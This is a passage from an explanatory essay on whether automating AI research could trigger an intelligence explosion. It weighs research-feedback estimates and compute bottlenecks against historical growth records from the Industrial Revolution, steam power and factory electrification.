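Progress can still be very fast for a while when φ + λ is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches experts at a similar running cost, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in research effort at λ = 0.75 makes progress about 180 times faster. Even if that acceleration fades, technology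 would double about 15 times before progress fell back to its old pace. If the old pace was one doubling a year, the burst would last about two and a half years. This calculation ignores limits on experiments, but it shows that AI could improve suddenly even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = λ/(1−φ). If φ is below 1, *r* exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. For example, if AI software becomes three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, *r* is 1.

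Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several published estimates, including these:

| Field of AI research | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and no other limit appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

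Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, a calculation that counts only researchers overestimates *r*.

### Full and partial automation

In the models so far, AI does either none of the research or all of it. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the cases in between in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They found that automating all research can produce a singularity, but not if only people can do a fixed share of tasks and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

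Partial automation can be enough to accelerate growth if tasks substitute for one another more easily. At an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 1, research effort rises with *A*^*s* when AI does a share *s* of the tasks, and the condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ*s* > 1. In the accelerating example above, AI would have to do only a third of the tasks. But Tadepalli notes that models of AI and growth usually set ε between 0.5 and 0.67, where leaving a fixed share of tasks to humans eventually stops the acceleration.

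In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate without full automation if the share of research tasks left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both must improve quickly, because the remaining human tasks hold research back if only efficiency improves, and improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the number of AI researchers.

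To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still have to do, and attributes slightly less than half of the trend to better software. On these figures, *r* for capability is 3.45.

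Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power AI needs for the same performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

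Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest gains. One of Tadepalli's sources puts the annual gain at about 3.2-fold, while another implies only about 9% once it excludes improvements that depend on larger computers. Because these estimates are so far apart, the 49% figure mainly reflects a lack of knowledge.

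The capability estimate seems less certain than the simulations suggest. It assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, and that METR's tasks are representative of AI research. A good researcher may need only an afternoon to choose which question to study, yet AI could remain bad at this long after it can complete month-long programming projects.

### Davidson's estimate of three years

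Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* accounts for partial automation and estimates that takeoff in capabilities, from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, will take about three years. Davidson combined a growth model of this kind with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

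The three-year estimate depends on how much more "effective" computing power the later AI requires and how quickly developers obtain it. Effective computing power includes better algorithms as well as more chips, so tripling the efficiency of software counts the same as tripling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every task takes about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI to do a fifth of them. To cover that gap in three years, effective computing power must grow about 22-fold a year.

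Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power 12- to 15-fold a year, which would close Davidson's gap in about three and a half years. In Davidson's model, developers spend more as AI becomes more valuable, and AI speeds up research on chips and software.

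The result depends mostly on the size of the gap. At a growth rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, closing a 100-fold gap would take less than two years, and closing a millionfold gap would take more than five. Nobody has measured the gap, because nobody has built either kind of AI as Davidson defines them. His estimate of three years therefore combines a reasoned guess about the gap with a fairly well-measured trend.

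### What AI companies measure

Davidson published his model in 2023, when AI did little AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides this work into 378 kinds of task, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each, but publishes only the totals. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

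None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half the work to double the speed this way. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still do, or smaller, because people have to check its output and wait for experiments.

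Most estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from asking the people who use it. Anthropic researchers reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while the technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Self-reports deserve suspicion, and METR's 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down.

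Cunningham and colleagues compare these gains with the gain that acceleration would need to sustain itself. They measure AI's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

- *r*, which they set at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index
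- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a given proportion, which they estimate at about 6.5

The second number, the productivity gain per point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If researchers' productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, and if it only doubled, by about 4%. A gain of 15% at every point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

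Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be strengthening. The recent figure could also be higher than the 9% average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs are now growing much faster than the calculation assumes. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up as well, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

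METR (2026) published comments on the paper by two of its authors, who call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding is evidence that such an acceleration has not yet begun. It is much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, because the quantity that matters most is the hardest to measure and the most likely to rise as AI improves.

### Computing power, experiments and time

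The equations treat research as something AI can do by thinking, but AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If more AI researchers shared the same computers, each could run fewer experiments.

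Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers and experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that the stock of computers is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies effort by only about 1.4, which halves the effective value of *r*. Even the central estimate for language models, 1.89, would fall to 0.95, and progress would eventually slow. If researchers and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, adding researchers raises effort even less.

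Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. As Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence, software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Developers can already predict some results from small experiments, so experiments may not need to grow that fast. AI companies could settle much of this by testing it directly, for example by giving some teams more staff and others more computers.

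Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Tadepalli cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI models with and without later improvements. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. The rest came from improvements that help large models most. If this pattern continues, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of computers could discover much better algorithms and gain little from them until someone built more data centres. This is the most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone, because it applies however clever the AI researchers become.

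The time each round of improvement takes also limits acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a singularity requires this time to approach zero. In the accelerating example, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run takes today, and the eighth takes only about a month. Developers could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much shorter the rounds can get.

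If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite, but progress can still be fast. If every further doubling took three months, AI would still improve 16-fold a year. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Takeoff would be slow in Christiano's sense only if something also limited the size of each improvement.

### From better AI to a larger economy

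The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the combined effort of AI systems has been growing about 25-fold a year, so once the two were equal, AI effort would soon far exceed human effort, even if AI didn't speed up its own development.

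The research equation gives a rough test of this claim. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. To make the same discoveries in a decade, effort must grow 50-fold in ten years and, at every stage, be 10^(1/λ) times as large as at the same stage of the slower path, or about 22 times as large if λ = 0.75. By the end of the decade, effort would have to be about 1,100 times its present level, whatever the value of φ. If AI effort kept growing 25-fold a year, it would reach that level a little more than two years after matching human effort.

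If the trend continued, there would be enough thinking for a century of progress. But progress in medicine, energy or materials also needs laboratories, prototypes and trials, which can't grow 25-fold a year. The claim is most plausible for fields where researchers can replace physical experiments with calculation, or where robots can build and run the laboratories.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which advances in one speed up research in others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software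 research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough.

The simulation requires AI to do all software research in addition to the 5%, so its conditions are harder to meet than they may look. Anthropic's own measure for August was 26%. The economic feedback is also slower than the feedback in software, because companies have to build power stations, chip factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

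Economic feedback could still make up for weak feedback in software. Cunningham and colleagues require the product to exceed 1, and with the optimistic gain of 9% per point it is slightly below 0.6. In their extended model, computers and data bought with AI's earnings can supply the missing 0.4 or so. The earnings need not come from faster growth in the whole economy, since an AI company can expand its own research as its revenue grows.

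Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. AI can quickly test whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, and learn from the result, but it gets slower and less reliable feedback in biology or running a business. In the near term, they consider self-sustaining acceleration more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Software and mathematics could then advance very rapidly while economic growth changed little, unless the AI researchers also discovered how to make AI learn from much less experience.

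## The Industrial Revolution and the long record of growth

Growth would have to accelerate greatly to become explosive. The only large acceleration that economists can measure with much confidence is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Annual growth in British output rose from well under 1% before it to more than 2% in the middle of the nineteenth century, a change that took roughly a hundred years.

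### British growth from 1700 to 1870

Nobody compiled national accounts during the Industrial Revolution, so historians reconstruct output sector by sector. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published the standard estimates in 1992, for a few benchmark years. They had no direct measure of farm output, so they inferred it from demand. For 1700 to 1760, for example, they assumed that people bought 0.7% more food when their incomes rose by 1%.

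In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) built a yearly series and measured farming directly. They took crop yields from farm accounts and from probate inventories, which list what people owned when they died. They multiplied the yields by the acreage sown, then subtracted the grain farmers kept for seed and animal feed. They made similar calculations for milk, meat and wool, then added industry and services, weighting each sector by its share of the economy.

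| Period | Output growth per year, Crafts and Harley | Output growth per year, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Growth per person, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 1.22% |

The two series show almost the same growth from 1700 to 1830, at 1.06% and 1.04% a year. They differ within that period mainly because of farming. Crafts and Harley estimate that farm output grew by only 0.13% a year between 1760 and 1780, while Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimate 0.74%. After 1801, Crafts and Harley's estimate of farm growth is the higher of the two.

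Both series show much slower growth during the Industrial Revolution than historians once believed. An influential index of industrial output from 1955 covered only 56% of industry, and using it for the whole meant assuming that the rest grew at the same rate. Cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing branches, were both in the covered part, so they received nearly twice their proper weight. If cotton and iron made up 10% of industry and grew by 6% a year while everything else grew by 1%, industry as a whole would grow by 1.5%, but an index of this kind would show 1.9%. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* corrected the weights in 1982 and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

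Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates imply that British output doubled between 1700 and about 1790, again by about 1832, and a third time by about 1861. These doublings took about 90, 42 and 29 years, so the second and third each took about half to two thirds as long as the one before. The Industrial Revolution in Britain was therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and close to the slow end of Davidson's scale. Crafts's (2021) review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, also finds a gradual acceleration and rejects the word "take-off".

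Cowen told Patel that the Industrial Revolution may be the most important event in human history, and that growth during it was typically about 1.5% a year, which is close to the measured rate for 1780 to 1830. An economy can therefore transform human life without growing quickly by modern standards, if the growth continues.

### When productivity began to rise

Output can grow simply because there are more people. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate productivity from population in England by using wages. In the simplest version of their model,

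*W* = (1 − α) × *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^α

where *W* is the wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how important land is. If α is 0.5, halving the number of workers raises the wage by 2^0.5, or about 41%, because each remaining worker has more land. Productivity has risen only if wages are higher than the formula predicts for the number of people alive.

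The plague provides a natural experiment. Between 1300 and 1450, the English population fell by half and wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not changed. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages predicted. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

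Even the last figure is only about 0.5% a year, and it depends heavily on how the model treats land. The model lets α, the importance of land, change after 1760, and its estimated value falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. Holding α constant raises estimated productivity growth in the early nineteenth century from 5% to 16% per decade. The paper attributes the fall in α to the spread of coal, which supplied energy that people had previously obtained from land by growing wood or feeding horses, and describes land before then as a severe bottleneck.

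This seems to be the most useful result for the dispute about AI. Much of Britain's acceleration came from escaping a bottleneck, which supports the optimists' belief that economies find ways around scarce inputs. But the escape took about a century, and nobody in 1760 could have known it would happen.

### How much steam contributed

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To measure what steam then did for the economy, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, the method of dividing growth among its sources. A technology contributes in two ways:

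- Workers have more of the equipment. This contribution is the growth in equipment per worker multiplied by the share of national income that goes to the equipment's owners.
- The equipment gets cheaper to run for the same work. This contribution is the total saving as a share of output, spread over the years.

Steam engines other than locomotives added about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth between 1870 and 1910. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines' owners received 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 points a year. The rest came from cheaper power. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices, which saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of output, on the 9.66 million horsepower in use. Spread over forty years, that saving adds about 0.05 points a year.

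The contribution was tiny before 1830 because Britain had so little steam power.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, and steam engines were then about 1.5% of the country's capital. The early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Watt's design needed 12.5 lb of coal for work that had taken earlier engines 30 lb. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 lb by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 lb by the early twentieth. But they required much better boilers, and textile mills could not use them profitably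 until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture used hardly any.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports how much steam, including railways, added to labour productivity growth. Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.41 points, most of it from railways, between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

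Growth accounting can't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, and these figures leave out gains that the engines' owners didn't earn, such as those from factories moving closer together. Crafts argues that such gains were negligible before 1850, because inventors originally developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. The gains may have been much larger afterwards, when engines could deliver smoother power. If so, steam contributed more to growth than his totals show, and its contribution came even later.

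Bouscasse and colleagues credit the coal-powered steam engine with freeing the economy from its dependence on land after 1760. This seems somewhat at odds with how few engines Britain had for most of that period. Part of the explanation may be that people also burned coal for heat, which frees woodland without any engine.

Steam power is good evidence that a famous invention can take generations to raise productivity, but weaker evidence that AI must take as long. The cost of steam power fell about fivefold between 1800 and 1910. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power AI needs for a given performance falls 2.5-fold a year, which would cut the cost of that performance fivefold in less than two years. Steam was slow partly because the engines were poor and expensive for decades, and that stage may be much shorter for AI. Reorganising workplaces could still take a long time.

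### Wages and jobs meanwhile

Wages rose very slowly during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen called the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who popularised the comparison between this period and AI, reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%.

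Crafts recalculated the comparison from newer data in his 2020 paper and found a smaller gap. Output per worker and the purchasing power of earnings both grew strikingly little from 1770 to 1820, by 16% and 12%. By 1840 they were 44% and 27% above their 1770 levels, and by 1860 they were 64% and 55% above. Earnings fell behind for a few decades and then mostly caught up.

The two sides also disagree about who received the gains. Allen estimated that workers' share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimated that it rose slightly, to 60%. The estimates differ because Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, which rose relative to the price of what British workers made as exports such as cotton cloth got cheaper. To calculate workers' share of output, one should adjust wages and output by the same prices, as Crafts does. By his estimates, profits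 rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

Population growth explains much of the slow rise in wages. The population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites models in which the older economy could sustain population growth of at most about 0.5% a year without wages falling, and he calculates that growth at the 1770–1820 rate would once have cut real wages by about a quarter. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the stagnation in wages to rapid population growth.

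Some parts of the economy changed much faster than the averages suggest. Handloom weavers gained at first from the mechanisation of spinning, because cheap yarn gave them more to weave. Their wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Power looms then replaced them. By 1830 their wages were back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. A large occupation could therefore lose most of its workers within a generation while the economy grew by less than 2% a year, so slow growth in total output would not guarantee a gentle transition for particular workers.

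### Growth over thousands of years

Over a much longer period, the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a larger acceleration in growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided two million years of world output into three "growth modes", each with a fairly steady rate. According to the rounded figures in his later article, *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), output doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era.

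Growth became nearly 300 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. Another increase of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson noted that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, including the present one, and took this as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century. He does not claim that the pattern explains why a new mode would begin, and two transitions are little evidence for the size of a third.

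David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model, described in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), allows for random shocks. The fitted growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so it rises by about 46% each time output doubles. As in the accelerating research models, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and the median estimate of that date is 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out.

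Roodman's curve also fits the recent past badly. Without random shocks, output on the curve reaches infinity after 1/(0.55 × *g*) years, where *g* is the present growth rate. World output grows by about 3% a year, so it would reach infinity about 60 years after 2019, around 2080. For output to reach infinity by 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. Anyone who proposes a theory of steady acceleration has to explain why world growth has not accelerated for half a century.

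The philosopher Ben Garfinkel made the main objection to both analyses in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that figures for population and output in the distant past are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. If growth rose tenfold within a century around 3500 BC, for example, estimates a thousand years apart would show only average growth before and after, and a smooth curve would pass close to all of them.

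Even in England, which has some of the best records in the world, historians disagree about whether the economy grew at all in the later Middle Ages. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600 and a rise of only about a fifth in the following century. Some of the gap may be real, because output per person can rise without productivity growth if people work more days or use more equipment. But estimates of productivity itself also differ. In an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

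Bouscasse and colleagues also can't rule out very slow growth before 1500. Their margin of error includes both zero and the tiny rate that the economist Michael Kremer inferred from estimates of world population. Kremer's rate fits a smooth acceleration over hundreds of thousands of years, while a rate of zero fits a sudden start in 1600. If the English evidence can't show which account is right, estimates of world output in 5000 BC can't either.

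If growth accelerates steadily with the size of the economy, it should pick up again before long even without any particular invention. If the record instead consists of separate jumps, the forecast depends on whether AI is an invention like farming or the factory, which can't be determined from the growth figures.

### Whether output has ever doubled without a slower doubling first

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's test to the past by checking whether world output has ever doubled in some number of years, *n*, without first having doubled within 4*n* years. It uses estimates of world output from a Wikipedia table, most of which came from a series that economist Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, it calculates how long output had taken to double and checks whether an earlier doubling had been completed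 in at most four times as many years.

They found two apparent exceptions, both in prehistory or close to it:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, apparently without ever having doubled in as few as 24,000. This period includes the start of farming.

The second exception relies on extrapolation. Towards the end of the preceding period, the table shows output growing by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. Doubling would have required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

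The 300 years after 1300 also come close to counting. Output doubled in that period but had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before it. The case does not count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. AI Impacts adds that output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

The Industrial Revolution is not an exception in the world figures either, so of the two great transitions, farming apparently fails Christiano's test and industry passes it. Hanson similarly found that the transition to farming was sharper because farming replaced hunting, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry and farming complemented each other. The same distinction separates tasks that substitute easily for one another from tasks that don't.

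This agreement deserves little weight because both exceptions fall where the figures are least reliable, and a different guess about output in 10,000 BC could remove one of them. Still, the test refutes the claim that a fast takeoff in this sense would have no precedent. Anyone who uses history to rule one out has to explain why they exclude the farming transition.

### Steady growth in the United States

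Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. The rate has varied from decade to decade, and it collapsed during the Depression, but the long-run trend has been steady. Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet during this period, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Cowen treats this as a warning against extreme forecasts. He told Patel that adopting AI would be "a tough slog, like the printing press, like electricity".

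The record is strong evidence that AI's evident usefulness is not enough to predict faster growth. People who lived through any of these inventions could see that it was transforming daily life, and many must have expected growth to rise with it, but they would have been wrong every time.

But the inventions may have been important even though growth stayed steady. Each technology is eventually exhausted, and growth would have slowed without a new one to replace it. On this interpretation, a succession of great inventions kept growth at 2%, and AI might merely be the next. That would make even Cowen's extra half a percentage point a bold forecast.

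The argument from steady growth is weakest if AI can replace workers in general. Electricity and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Neither could expand the workforce or do research unaided, the two things that make growth accelerate in the theoretical models. A century and a half of steady growth with human workers is therefore weak evidence about growth without them, though it is informative about the years before AI reaches that point, which could be many.

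The period is also short compared with earlier growth modes, and it lies entirely within a single mode. An economist in Britain in 1760 with perfect statistics for the previous sixty years would have seen output growing by about 0.6% a year and might reasonably have predicted that this rate would continue. The forecast would have been fairly accurate for about twenty years and then become steadily worse. By the middle of the next century, growth was four times as fast.

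### What one or two revolutions can support

Economic growth rates can rise many times over and stay high, as they have before, so the present rate isn't fixed. Explosive growth of 30% a year would be ten times the present rate, but earlier increases were proportionally larger, so the size of the jump alone doesn't make it impossible. The record supports little beyond this because it contains only two past revolutions. They can't give us a probability that AI will cause a third, and even if both were slow, two cases would be weak evidence that the next would be slow too.

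Even the lesson about speed depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Britain's acceleration took about a century, which suggests that an AI transition would take many decades. But British output doubled only about twice in that time, and economies now double much faster, so an AI transition could be faster too. If world output takes 23 years to double next, as it would at 3% growth, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output will be doubling in less than a year within about half a century. That would still be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. One well-measured case isn't enough to tell whether years or doublings are the right unit.

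## Electricity, computers and the delay before productivity rose

Steam engines were weak and expensive for decades, which helps explain why they took so long to raise productivity. Electric motors were reliable by 1885, yet American factories gained little from them until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the disappointing results of computers in his own day. The comparison is now a standard argument that AI will need decades to raise output per hour.

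### From one engine to many motors

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. The shafts turned all day even when hardly any machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Belts ran between floors through holes that let fires spread.

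Thomas Edison began selling power from central stations in 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883. Early motors only replaced the steam engines that turned a factory's shafts. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

Large factories often had little reason to do even this. Devine notes in his 1982 report *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that small steam engines burned 7 to 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, while large ones burned as little as 1.5 lb. Electricity from a central station therefore saved money for a small printer but not for a big mill, unless the mill could get cheap hydroelectric power from a distance.

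In the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Group drive let a department shut down or work overtime on its own. Factories also typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but energy was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

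The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move through the space where the shafts had been. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting. Firms could build lighter, single-storey factories in which materials moved steadily from one end to the other.

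In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30%, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from early adopters who were pleased with the results, so they probably overstate what an average factory could expect. Still, the reported gains are far larger than any possible saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

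### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows what share of the power capacity in American factories was electric and how quickly output per hour grew. The shares come from Devine's 1982 report, and the growth rates are calculated from the index in the same report.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Annual growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 2.4% |
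| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, but productivity grew more slowly than in any other decade in the table. Productivity surged in the following decade, when unit drive became common. In that decade, factories raised output by 64% with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work.

Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine used engineering debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electricity supply to infer when unit drive spread. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

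David and Wright used annual data to check whether the surge partly reflected the choice of dates, since 1919 was an unusual year just after a war. They found that trend growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then grew by more than 5%. The acceleration occurred in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a general cause rather than a few chance inventions.

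Electricity was an important cause of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity, but not the only one. David estimated in 1990 that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. David and Wright also emphasise the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and had more reason to use labour efficiently. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading at the time.

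Even this surge had a limited effect on the whole economy. Total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade, but by only 14% in farming and 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Why factories waited

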